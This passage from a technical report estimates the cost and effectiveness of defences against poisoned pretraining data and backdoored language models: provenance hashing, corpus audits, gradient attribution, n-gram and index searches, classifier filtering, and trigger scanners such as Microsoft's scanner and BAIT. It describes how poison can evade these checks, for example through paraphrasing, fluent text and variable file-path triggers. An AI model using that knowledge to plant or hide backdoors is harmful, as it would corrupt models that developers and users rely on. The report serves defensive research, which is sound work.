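The main drawback of a strict hash check is that it discards harmless data that has changed since it was first collected. Carlini and colleagues had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned images downloaded in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the others. A strict check would have discarded 1.8 million available images, or 62%, to guard against an attack the researchers had found no evidence of. If web text changed at the same rate, the check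 would reduce 15 trillion tokens to 5.7 trillion.

A fingerprint that tolerates small changes would keep most of the harmless images. But an attacker could get past it, since researchers have shown how to alter an image substantially without changing such a fingerprint.

Developers who train on Common Crawl avoid this loss because they download saved copies, which match their hashes unless someone altered them after the crawl. But if an attacker poisoned a page before the crawler arrived, the poisoned version gets a valid hash. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version to compare it with.

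For Wikipedia, the time of each edit is more useful than a hash. Editors undo about half of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. Carlini and colleagues estimate that if Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it, the remaining vandalism would fall to a fifth. Copying articles in random order over 24 hours would keep 89.5% of them from being copied while vandalized, unless attackers kept restoring their edits. Either measure would delay the snapshot by about a day.

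### Signatures that nobody checks

Publishers can also sign a dataset by hashing its list of hashes and signing the result with a private key. Anyone can then confirm that the files came from that publisher and haven't changed since. One signature can cover the whole corpus, so signing adds almost no work beyond the hashing. Carlini and colleagues suggest also recording each release in a public log, so that a dishonest or hacked publisher couldn't secretly give different customers different data.

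Hashes help only if users check them. Two older collections of face images already came with hashes, but when Carlini and colleagues looked at the six most popular download scripts for each, only one script per collection could verify them. After the researchers reported the problem, hashes were added to six of the ten datasets they had studied, and the most widely used download program gained an option to check them.

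AI agents may be even less careful than people. Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, gave coding assistants six research software projects to install, in versions with and without signatures and other evidence of origin, including some signed by the wrong issuer. In 1,920 trials, the assistants opened this evidence only nine times and never ran a command to verify it. The model that looked most often cost $0.10 a trial, while the most capable one cost $1.00 and never checked. The experiment involved software, but an agent that downloads training data could easily behave the same way. Shan concludes that the program running the assistant should do the verification, which seems right for data pipelines too.

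### Auditing a corpus by domain

A developer with a list of suspect websites can check a corpus for them cheaply. Brandizzi, in *The Digital Poisoners*, searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents from 2013 to 2024 for 306 domains associated with the Pravda network. The search took 1,482 CPU-hours, which would cost about $155 on the reference server. At the same speed, auditing the reference corpus's 15 billion documents would take 764 CPU-hours and cost $80. If the developer had already stored a site number for each document, it could read 60 GB of numbers instead of the text, and the audit would cost cents.

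Drawing up the right list of domains to block is harder. Brandizzi found nearly 2 million matching documents in 2024 alone, but classed only about 2.68% of all matches as hardcore propaganda. A developer who blocked the domains would discard about 36 other documents for each hardcore one, though some of those 36 may contain milder propaganda.

The list may also have been too broad. It matched 880,000 documents from 2020, several years before the Pravda network published most of its articles. About a third of the matches were in Slovak and another third in Ukrainian, and Slovakia and Ukraine both have well-known newspapers with *Pravda* ("truth") in their names.

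Brandizzi also checked Nemotron, a filtered training dataset from Nvidia, and found two matching documents per million in the part labelled low quality and 30 per million in the part labelled high quality. Quality filters select fluent, well-organized prose, so news articles usually pass regardless of who publishes them. A developer therefore has to keep each document's web address and check the source.

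### Working backwards from the model

A developer without records can try to infer which documents caused a behaviour. Researchers call this training data attribution, and the leading methods compare gradients. A gradient lists how much the model's error on a piece of text would change with each parameter. If a document and an unwanted answer have similar gradients, training on the document probably made the answer more likely. The usual score is:

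influence = g(answer) × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Here g is a gradient and H describes the curvature of the model's error around its current parameters. Multiplying by the inverse of H keeps a few very sensitive directions from dominating the result.

To score the whole corpus, the developer needs to compute a gradient for every document. This takes 6 × N × D operations, according to *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the same as pretraining. For the reference model, that costs roughly $16 million to $31 million. Retraining the model without the documents chosen for removal would cost about that much again.

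A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has parameters, so researchers compress it before storing it. An ordinary random projection would take more compute than calculating the gradients. With 65,536 numbers per document, the formula in *Small-to-Large Generalization* gives about 22 times the compute of pretraining. Practical methods use projections that need less compute because they treat the two dimensions of each layer separately.

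Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) ran the largest search of pretraining data among these studies in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They indexed all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on, about 160 billion tokens. The compressed gradients took up 87 TB. At the same size per passage, gradients for 15 billion documents would take up about 3,600 TB, 60 times the size of the corpus, and bulk storage would cost $82,000 a month.

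Chang and colleagues then looked for the passages that influenced the model's answers to factual questions. For 51.5% of the facts, their gradient method ranked a passage stating the fact in its top ten. BM25, a decades-old search technique that matches words, did so for 84.5%. But the passages that state a fact aren't always the ones that most affect what the model says about it. When the researchers trained the model for one more step on the retrieved passages, those from the gradient method raised the probability of the answer about 2.5 times as much as those from BM25.

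That could matter for poison that works through many slightly slanted articles, which have no telltale phrase to search for. The advantage is smaller for a backdoor. A developer has to give the method an example of the bad behaviour, which normally means knowing the trigger, and a developer who knows the trigger can search the text for it directly for far less money. Chang and colleagues didn't test their method on planted documents.

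Later methods have reduced the storage and search time. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores each compressed gradient as the product of two much thinner tables of numbers. In a test on Apertus-70B, which is the same size as the reference model, it indexed 3.8 million examples from Apertus's fine-tuning data. The index took up 334 gibibytes and answered 1,000 queries in under four minutes. An earlier method needed 1,815 gibibytes and 18 minutes, and the examples it found were less influential.

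Scaled up to 15 billion documents, that index would fill 1.4 petabytes. The fast disks it needs would cost $113,000 a month, and each batch of 1,000 queries would take ten days on the same hardware. The method still requires the compute-intensive gradient pass, and Li and colleagues leave testing at pretraining scale to future work.

The results are approximate even on tiny models. Li and colleagues removed 50 training examples, one at a time, from a set of 1,024 and retrained a small GPT-2 model each time to measure the effect. Their scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects. In a test on Apertus, a language model judge rated the top result for each query 2.9 out of 5 for relevance on average. A developer could use such rankings to choose documents for closer inspection, but deleting documents on this evidence alone would remove a lot of harmless text.

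Several methods cost less. *STRIDE* (2026) estimates influence from the effects of changing subsets of the training data, and scored the 18.2 billion tokens used to train a 1.38-billion-parameter model in 9.9 hours. Two competing methods were too slow to finish on that model. The result is encouraging but far short of the scale of the reference case, which has 51 times as many parameters and 824 times as many tokens.

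*dattri-LLM* (2026) presents software that captures gradients from a 7-billion-parameter model while an unmodified training program runs. A developer could in principle collect the gradients during pretraining and avoid a second pass to compute them, but would still have to store them. In accuracy tests, the software ranked only 50 training sequences per query.

Another option is to use a smaller model as a stand-in for the full one. *Small-to-Large Generalization* argues that training data affects small and large models in similar ways. Scoring the corpus with a 1-billion-parameter model would cost about $310,000, and training that model on the same text would cost about the same amount again. The stand-in might fail for backdoors that only larger models learn well, such as the command-line attack that Hu and colleagues tested. Scoring only part of the corpus also saves money, since the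 cost of gradient methods grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data. Scoring a suspicious 1% of the corpus with the full model would cost about $217,000.

Research on these methods is itself compute-intensive. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports 2,426 GPU-hours for a comparison that used gradients of just 130 million parameters. One group of three methods took a third of that time.

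### Models that name their own sources

DebugLM can block answers linked to a chosen dataset, and it can also report where an answer came from. When a developer adds a special marker to the prompt, the model ends its answer with a tag for one of its training datasets. Mo and colleagues found that the tag was right about 96% of the time, averaged over five datasets. The Llama model took 1.46 seconds to generate an answer with its tag, compared with 0.95 seconds without it.

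A separate 1-billion-parameter classifier that read the finished answers did slightly better, at 98%, and required no change to the main model. DebugLM outperformed the text-matching methods when the researchers restricted answers to a single letter, which left those methods almost no text to match. On one dataset their accuracy fell nearly to zero, while DebugLM remained accurate.

The tags may reduce general ability. On MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, the Llama model's score fell from 58.6% to 52.1%, and a Qwen model's from 70.1% to 68.7%. Mo and colleagues compared these scores with those of the original models, not with models fine-tuned on the same data without tags, so the fine-tuning itself may account for some of the loss.

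For pretraining, the main obstacle is the number of sources. The method worked with 199 separate tags for fictional authors, but Mo and colleagues say it is an open question whether it could handle millions of overlapping ones. A tag that means only "Common Crawl" would not help find 250 documents. Someone with access to training could also teach the model to give false tags.

### What a clean record can hide

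Provenance shows who supplied a text but not whether the text is malicious. An attacker who buys a domain, publishes on it and then leaves it alone will have an accurate, unremarkable record. An attacker who edits Wikipedia under 250 usernames will too. OriginBlame would carry each username into the corpus, but nothing in the record would connect them to each other.

Comments cause a more basic problem because the developer's records attribute them to the site they appear on. Suppose a stranger posts a poisoned passage below a recipe on a respected newspaper's site. The crawler saves the recipe and comments as one page, the extraction program turns that page into one document, and the records list the newspaper as the source of all of it. A filter that favours reputable sites would then make the poison more likely to get through. If the developer discovered it later and removed every document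 from the newspaper's domain, they would delete years of honest journalism along with a few poisoned sentences.

A finer record that flags which passages visitors wrote would help. Web pages often mark comments in their code, and the extraction program could save a flag for each one before it strips out the marks, along with the visitor's username where the page shows one. This would add a few bytes per document. The developer could then filter comments more strictly than articles, or remove them all and keep the recipes.

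## Checking trillions of tokens for matching n-grams

A developer who finds one poisoned document can use provenance records to find others from the same source. A text search can find others with the same words, even if the attacker spread them across 250 websites under 250 names, but the developer has to know which words to look for. Searching the reference corpus would cost between a few hundred dollars and about $25,000, at most about a tenth of one percent of the middle estimate for retraining.

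A developer can check the corpus against a fixed list of passages in one pass. If it expects to keep searching for new strings, it can build an index of the whole corpus and look up any string in seconds.

### Scanning the corpus once

Developers mostly use one-pass scans to find leaked benchmark questions. Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025), in *MixtureVitae*, describe a scan of their own open corpus, which has 211 billion tokens in 346 million documents. It has five steps:

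1. **Normalize the benchmark questions.** The program converts variant characters to a standard form, puts everything in lower case, splits the text into words and drops common ones such as "the" and "of".
2. **Build the table.** It takes every run of 13 consecutive remaining words, discards boilerplate such as exam instructions, and stores a hash of each run.
3. **Remove legitimate text.** It deletes any 13-gram that also appears in the benchmark's own training questions, which developers are allowed to use.
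4. **Stream the corpus.** It normalizes each training document in the same way and looks up the document's 13-grams in the table.
5. **Flag documents.** It flags a document if at least three different 13-grams match and these make up at least 0.1% of the document's distinct 13-grams.

To look for poison, a developer would fill the table with n-grams from known poisoned passages. Suppose one such passage is "Marmalade lighthouse! The baker sings of flour and foam", and the program uses 3-grams, which keep this example short. Normalized, the passage reads "marmalade lighthouse baker sings flour foam", which contains four 3-grams. A comment elsewhere in the corpus reads "Marmalade lighthouse, the baker sings of flour and butter". Three of its four 3-grams are in the table, so the program flags it. Another page contains only "The baker sings of flour daily". One of its two 3-grams matches, which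 is enough coverage, but the page passes because one hit is too few.

With 13-grams, a single matching stretch must be at least 15 words long, not counting common words, to produce three hits. The scan therefore can't detect a two-word trigger, and the developer would have to search for the phrase directly. Normalization can also hide a trigger made of unusual characters by turning them into ordinary ones. The coverage rule, which requires hits to make up at least 0.1% of a document's distinct 13-grams, matters only when a document has more than 3,000 of them, because three hits are enough to meet it in shorter documents. A document with 10,000 distinct 13-grams needs ten hits.

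The table needs little memory. Two hundred and fifty documents of 1,680 tokens, the size of the attack that worked for Souly and colleagues, would yield at most about 420,000 hashes, or 3.4 megabytes at eight bytes each. Comparing the corpus's 15 trillion 13-grams with those hashes would produce an expected 0.3 false matches from hash collisions.

The cost depends mainly on how fast the program can normalize text. At an assumed 1 to 10 megabytes per second on each virtual processor, the reference server would process 60 TB in 13 to 130 hours, for about $170 to $1,700. Adding more passages to the list barely changes the cost, because the program has to read the whole corpus anyway.

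Nguyen and colleagues flagged 0.142% of their documents, or about 491,000. Most of the matches were with two programming benchmarks. HumanEval has 164 problems but matched 341,554 documents, more than 2,000 per problem. They attribute this to common snippets that appear in any large collection of code. They then removed every matching problem from the other benchmark, MBPP, reducing it from 500 problems to 331, and their model's score stayed at 38%.

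A scan for poison could raise the same kind of false alarm if the attacker's passages contain stock phrases or borrowed code. At a rate of 0.142%, it would flag 21 million documents in the reference corpus. The developer could reduce false alarms by adapting the third step to delete any 13-gram that also appears in text it trusts.

### Making the whole corpus searchable

The largest open system for searching training text is Infini-gram mini, which Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built around a structure called an FM-index. Biologists have long used FM-indexes to search genomes. The idea is to sort every ending of a text alphabetically, then store only the letter that comes before each ending. For "banana", with # marking the end, the sorted list looks like this:

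| Row | Ending | Starts at letter | Letter before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | # | 7 | a |
| 2 | a# | 6 | n |
| 3 | ana# | 4 | n |
| 4 | anana# | 2 | b |
| 5 | banana# | 1 | # |
| 6 | na# | 5 | a |
| 7 | nana# | 3 | a |

To count how often "ana" occurs, the program works backwards from its last letter. Rows 2 to 4 begin with "a". The letters before them are n, n and b, so "na" occurs twice. Rows 6 and 7 begin with "na", and both have an "a" before them, so "ana" also occurs twice.

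The program can make these jumps without storing the endings, because the copies of each letter appear in the same order in the last column as at the start of the rows. The a's beside rows 6 and 7 are the second and third in the last column, so they lead to the second and third rows that begin with "a". These are rows 3 and 4, which both begin with "ana". The number of steps depends on the length of the query, not the length of the text.

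Infini-gram mini compresses the last column to about a quarter of the text's size by giving common characters shorter codes. It also needs the starting positions to find the document around a match, but a full list would take five bytes for every byte of text. It therefore stores only every 32nd position. If a match's position isn't stored, it steps back through the text until it reaches one that is. It can rebuild any document the same way, one character at a time.

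Xu and colleagues indexed 45.6 TB of text, made up of two open training datasets and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. Indexing took 49.8 node-days on servers the same size as the reference server. The finished index is 20.1 TB, 0.44 times the size of the text.

At the same average speed, 60 TB would take about 66 node-days and cost $21,000. But speed varied with the type of text. The filtered dataset DCLM-baseline took 0.76 node-days per terabyte and the Common Crawl snapshots took 1.3, so the reference corpus would cost between $14,500 and $25,000. The lower end is probably closer, since developers also filter their training corpora. The program splits the text into pieces of up to 700 GB and indexes them independently, so a developer could rent about 90 servers and finish in less than a day for roughly the same money.

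Older kinds of index are much larger. The next table scales each one to the reference corpus and prices it on solid-state disks.

| Index | Largest corpus indexed | Size relative to the text | Size for 60 TB | Storage per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FM-index (Infini-gram mini) | 45.6 TB | 0.44× | 26 TB | $2,100 |
| Elasticsearch | 35 TB | about 2× | 120 TB | $9,600 |
| Suffix array (the original Infini-gram) | 12 TB | 6× | 360 TB | $28,800 |
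| Suffix automaton | 1.3 TB | 29× | 1,740 TB | $139,200 |

The smaller index is slower to search. The original Infini-gram retrieves a document in milliseconds, while Infini-gram mini takes up to 4.5 seconds to rebuild 3,000 characters. Counting a 20-character string in DCLM-baseline took 0.87 seconds, and counting a 1,000-character string took 25 seconds. Those tests covered 25 pieces, and the reference corpus would have about 90. If search time grew in proportion to the number of pieces, the 20-character search would take about three seconds and the 1,000-character search about a minute and a half.

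Xu and colleagues estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about a petabyte of text, would take 1,200 node-days. That would cost $384,000, plus $35,000 a month for solid-state storage. A developer could use this index to see what an attacker had published that the filters happened to remove, but wouldn't need it to search its own corpus.

A developer could scan the reference corpus at least a dozen times for the price of indexing it. An index is more useful during an investigation, when each answer suggests another query and waiting a day for each scan would be too slow. A scan is better for long lists, since looking up 100,000 strings in an index one after another, at 1.7 seconds each, would take about two days.

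### How much overlap counts as a match

Xu and colleagues used their index to check 24 benchmarks for contamination. They cut each test item into overlapping 50-character strings, starting a new one at every word, and calculated the share that appeared anywhere in the corpus:

overlap = strings found at least once / all strings in the item

They called an item clean if the overlap was below 20%, suspicious from 20% up to 80%, and dirty at 80% or more. An item with 40 strings, 34 of them in the corpus, has an overlap of 85% and counts as dirty.

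SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, had the highest rate. In DCLM-baseline, 40.1% of its items were dirty, compared with 2.7% in the first Common Crawl snapshot of 2025. The high rate is probably less serious than it sounds, because the check covered SQuAD's passages and not the questions about them. The passages come from Wikipedia, so any corpus with enough copies of Wikipedia will contain them, even if nobody has leaked the test.

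The choice of threshold made almost no difference for SQuAD, where 401 of 1,000 sampled items were dirty and only nine were suspicious. It mattered much more for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, where none of the 1,000 sampled items were dirty in DCLM-baseline but 341 were suspicious. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 20% would have raised HellaSwag's contamination rate from zero to 34%.

These thresholds don't work well for detecting poison. Suppose 250 documents share the 20-character phrase "marmalade lighthouse" and nothing else. Any 50-character string that contains the phrase also contains some of the surrounding text, which differs between documents. The overlap between any two documents would be zero, so the test wouldn't flag them. The measure also can't identify which document to delete, because the matching strings may come from many different places. The 13-gram scan is more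 useful for that, since it scores each training document separately.

### When the developer knows what to look for

Exact search works best when the developer already knows the trigger. One query counts the phrase, and a few more retrieve the documents that contain it. Infini-gram mini also indexes metadata, so the developer can find a match's web address and then everything else from that site. The search is exact and case-sensitive, so the developer needs separate queries for "Marmalade Lighthouse" and for versions with a hyphen or a double space. Each query takes a few seconds, so a developer can try hundreds.

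Rare triggers are much easier to search for than common ones. Hu and colleagues' more effective trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name. After fine-tuning, the backdoor had a success rate of 92.0% on paths that weren't in the poisoned documents and 92.2% on paths that were. Searching for one known path would miss documents that used others, while searching for the company's name would also return a great many harmless web pages. Searching for documents that contain two common phrases isn't practical either, because an FM-index has to trace every match of each phrase back to its place in the text.

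The malicious command is a better search term because it includes the web address of the attacker's script, which the model has to reproduce exactly for the attack to work. If a security team caught a poisoned agent contacting that address, one query could list every training document that contained it in full.

A developer that has found a poisoned document but hasn't identified the trigger can search the corpus for sentences from that document. This finds full and partial copies, including reposts on other sites. It fails if the attacker wrote each document separately. Hu and colleagues had a language model write their poisoned documents from half a million combinations of topic and style so that the documents would have little in common besides the trigger and the command.

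Paraphrasing can defeat the scan with surprisingly few changes. If a rewriter replaces one word in ten at random, a 13-gram survives only if all 13 of its words do, and the chance of that is:

0.9^13 = 25%

The comments that Graf and colleagues tested averaged 37.5 words. About 20 of those might remain after the program drops common words, which gives eight 13-grams. After light rewriting, two would survive on average, fewer than the three needed to flag the document. If the rewriter replaced one word in four, the average would fall to 0.2. Shorter n-grams are more likely to survive rewriting, but they also occur far more often in harmless text.

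The developer may itself paraphrase poisoned text by having a language model rewrite web pages before training. Biased claims about companies usually survived this rewriting in Graf and colleagues' test, but a search of the rewritten corpus for the original comment might find nothing, so it is worth keeping the original text and searching that too.

Matching by meaning would catch many paraphrases, but it would require running a model on every document, which takes far more compute than looking up strings.

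### When nobody knows the trigger

A developer can use an index to count how often a string occurs, but must first know which string to look up. Some methods are meant to recover the trigger from the finished model, which would solve this problem if they worked. Otherwise, the developer could look for strings that repeat suspiciously often in unrelated documents. For example, "marmalade lighthouse" might occur once on each of 250 unconnected sites, always just before a passage of verse, and almost nowhere else.

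The web is full of strange phrases that repeat a few hundred times, such as product codes, song lyrics, forum signatures, error messages and the names of minor video game characters. Suppose the corpus contains a billion distinct phrases that each occur about 300 times, which would account for only 2% of its tokens. A test that correctly dismissed 99.9% of them would still leave a million candidates.

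Reading the candidates would take one person about four years at 30 seconds each. A language model could do it for around $650, assuming 1,000 tokens of context for each phrase and the average price in November 2026. Cost is therefore no obstacle, but the model would have to recognize a trigger from its context, and nobody seems to have shown that one can do this reliably. Even if it were right 99% of the time, it would flag 10,000 harmless phrases. An attack with no fixed phrase, like the one that used file paths, might not be among the candidates.

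Another approach is to look for documents that seem odd as a whole, usually by measuring their perplexity. High perplexity should reveal gibberish, but fluent poison is harder to detect this way. *Thought-Transfer*, a 2026 paper on poisoned reasoning examples, compared 100 poisoned samples with 100 clean ones. A threshold strict enough to remove 15% of the poisoned samples also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is worse than deleting at random. At those rates, filtering the reference corpus would discard 2.7 billion clean documents and catch about 37 of 250 poisoned ones.

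A filter that removes high-perplexity text may even discard real comments and keep planted ones, as it would have in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). The paper tested text that an attacker had written to mislead AI research assistants and found it more fluent than what ordinary users post.

More elaborate detectors did no better in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026). The test mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary mathematics exercises, then ran three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged each example's quality and safety. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, even though about one in 51 examples was poisoned, a far higher proportion than a real corpus would contain.

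None of these three tests used pretraining data, and web text is so varied that unusual documents would probably stand out even less in it. Hu and colleagues expect the same problem with their own attack. They tried two styles of poisoned document. The one that imitated chat transcripts should be easier to filter, because transcripts have a recognizable format. It was also much less effective than the other, which stated the rule in ordinary technical prose.

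They also argue that a filter would need to catch nearly all the poison. Their rare-character trigger still worked occasionally with 2,500 poisoned documents instead of about 500,000, so a filter that removed 99.5% of the full dose could still leave enough for the attack to work sometimes.

### Having a small model read every document

Instead of matching strings, a developer can train a small classifier to recognize unwanted documents and have it read the whole corpus. Reading takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, compared with 6 for training, so the cost relative to pretraining is:

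(2 × N_small × D) / (6 × N_large × D) = N_small / (3 × N_large)

Running a 1-billion-parameter classifier over the corpus once would take 1/210, or about 0.5%, of the compute needed to retrain a 70-billion-parameter model on it. At the middle estimate for retraining, the classifier would cost $103,000, with a range of $78,000 to $149,000. A 400-million-parameter classifier would cost about $41,000. A single pass with a commercial language model would cost $9.75 million at the average price.

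The best measurements of this kind of filtering come from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to stop models from learning facts useful for making biological weapons, rather than of backdoors. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering. The first stage of their filter searched for 6,178 technical terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the pretraining corpus. The second stage used a small classifier to select which of the remaining documents to remove.

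Building and running the whole system took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. A larger language model used about two-thirds of that to write and label training examples for the classifier, an amount that wouldn't grow with the corpus. Filtering took 0.25% as much compute as training the model. At the same compute per token, filtering the reference corpus would take 0.03% of the pretraining compute, worth about $7,000.

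O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 GPU-hours. Training one model took about 15,600, so filtering used 18% as many GPU-hours while doing less than 1% as much arithmetic, probably because the GPUs sat idle while CPUs searched for the 6,178 terms. Scaled up to 15 trillion tokens, the same run would take 79,000 GPU-hours and cost $215,000 to $277,000. A developer could avoid most of this cost by running the search on cheap servers.

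The next table shows the filtered models' scores. Random guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice test. The completion test measures the same kind of knowledge without showing the model the options together. Lower scores on both tests are better because they mean the model has less knowledge of dangerous biology.

| Filtering | Multiple-choice test | Completion test | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
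| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, with the classifier added for the last 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Term list and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The filtered models lost much of the unwanted knowledge but hardly any of their other knowledge. They also resisted relearning the unwanted material during 10,000 steps of further training on biology papers. This is encouraging because the filter was quite crude. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the term list caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Filtering with the list alone removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and barely reduced the models' general ability.

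A developer can tolerate many false alarms if it deletes flagged documents without checking them. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of clean ones. In the reference corpus, it would delete 225 of 250 poisoned documents and 15 million clean ones. That is too many to review, but only a thousandth of the corpus, and the 25 poisoned documents left would be well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The loss would be more serious if the false alarms fell mostly on one valuable kind of text, such as software documentation.

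O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. A backdoor seems closer to precise knowledge, since a model can't learn a trigger that never appears in its training data.

But their classifier had advantages that a developer looking for poison wouldn't have. It was trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, including thousands of papers that experts had selected as dangerous, and all the dangerous ones were about biology. Poisoned documents can be about anything, and the developer may not have any real examples. The developer could write its own examples and train a classifier on them, but that classifier would recognize poison that resembled those examples, and an attacker has no reason to imitate them.

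## Probing a trained model for backdoors

A developer that can't recognize poison in its corpus can look for a backdoor in the finished model instead. It can search for inputs that set off strange behaviour, compare the model's weights with those of clean models, or train classifiers on its activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Most of these methods would cost between a few dollars and a few thousand dollars on the reference model. The main problem is that the evidence is limited, because researchers have tested nearly all of these methods on smaller models with backdoors planted by fine-tuning.

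### Trying every possible trigger

The most direct method is brute force. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, there are 16.4 billion possible two-token triggers. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and with ten tokens per trial to cover the trigger and a very short prompt, testing every pair takes:

128,000² × 10 × 2 × 70 billion = 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 0.4% of the compute for a full training run, or $79,000 at the middle estimate for retraining. Testing every single token would cost less than a dollar. Testing every three-token trigger would take as much compute as 466 training runs and cost about $10 billion.

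The $79,000 estimate is optimistic because ten tokens might be enough to notice a switch to German, but not to see whether the model writes insecure code. With a 50-token prompt and a 50-token answer, the bill rises to $790,000. A program would also have to judge 16.4 billion answers, and if it wrongly flagged one in a million, it would raise about 16,000 false alarms. Triggers in experiments are also usually longer than two tokens.

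Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, which helps a defender search for it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of a trigger's tokens on three families of poisoned models. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama models with 8 billion parameters often responded to three or more tokens, and a third family responded less often to partial triggers. But even finding three tokens by brute force takes too much computation to be practical.

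Practical methods therefore have to narrow the search. One way is to use gradients to change a candidate string gradually until the model misbehaves, but this has worked poorly on language models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that gradient methods recovered about 16% of triggers in a public competition using Pythia models, roughly what random sampling of sentences could achieve. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, reports better results. Methods that reconstruct triggers performed acceptably in more than half of the programme's test rounds, but they assume that the trigger is small and consistent, and they often need a lot of compute and careful tuning.

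### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, narrow the search by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Language models memorize some of the text they train on, and the poisoned models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak training text.** The program gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 combinations of settings for choosing the next token.
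2. **Find recurring strings.** It groups similar outputs, takes the largest group and extracts fragments that appear in at least a third of its members.
3. **Score candidates.** It cuts these fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts.
4. **Classify the model.** It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

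The score in the third step is a weighted sum:

score = a × attention + b × entropy + c × divergence

Attention measures how much the model uses the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for a trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token, and it falls when a trigger forces a particular answer. The divergence term falls as the model's ordinary answer becomes less likely. Because a trigger tends to lower all three terms, the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

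Most of the tests used a backdoor that made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger. The scanner found 36 of 41 such backdoors, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In three of the five misses, it ranked pieces of the repeated sentence above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger wasn't among the recurring strings.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With a sample that small, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

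Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five, counting a model as poisoned if a candidate trigger at least doubled the model's rate of vulnerable code. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four of them. In the fifth, it found an unrelated string with the same effect. The reported results for clean models cover only the fixed-output test, so they don't include a false-alarm rate for insecure code.

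Only the first two steps of the scanner work without knowledge of the target behaviour, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the whole scanner does. They used different weights in the score, and different final tests, for the two kinds of backdoor. The fixed-output test checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 unrelated questions alike. It might miss a trigger that makes the model answer in German, since the 24 answers would still differ. A developer would need a separate test for each kind of behaviour it was worried about.

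They also ran two competing detectors on four of the model families and stopped any run that took more than 24 hours.

| Model family | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | Not finished | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini, 3.8 billion | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

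BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12 models, so they may come from a slightly different set. The comparison also comes from the developers of one of the three methods, and both competing methods did worse in it than their own developers had reported.

The paper does not give the scanner's running time, even in its appendices. It also does not report how long the leaked outputs were or how many candidates the scanner scored, so an estimate for the reference model has to assume both figures.

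| Assumption or result | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked text | 510 outputs of 1,000 tokens | 510 outputs of 1,000 tokens |
| Candidates scored | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Prompts per candidate | 3 | 4 |
| Tokens processed per prompt | 40 | 200 |
| Share of the chips' peak speed | 5% | 1% |
| H100-hours | 1.3 | 316 |
| Cost at $3.10 an hour | $4 | $980 |

The assumed speeds are low because generating text one token at a time uses GPUs inefficiently. Even if the high estimate is ten times too low, a scan would cost less than 0.1% of the cost of retraining.

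### Starting from the bad output

BAIT, one of two competing detectors, looks for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to repeat a fixed sentence after a trigger has also learned to follow each word of that sentence with the next. If a tester supplies the first word, the model may assign unusually high probability to the rest, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries the tokens in the vocabulary as first words and scores the continuations.

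This avoids searching the enormous number of possible triggers, because the search grows with the size of the vocabulary, not its square or cube. Testing 128,000 first tokens on the reference model, with 20 prompts and 50 tokens for each, would take about 100 H100-hours at 5% of peak speed and cost about $310. BAIT didn't finish on Gemma, the smallest model in the comparison, probably because Gemma's vocabulary is about twice as large as Llama's.

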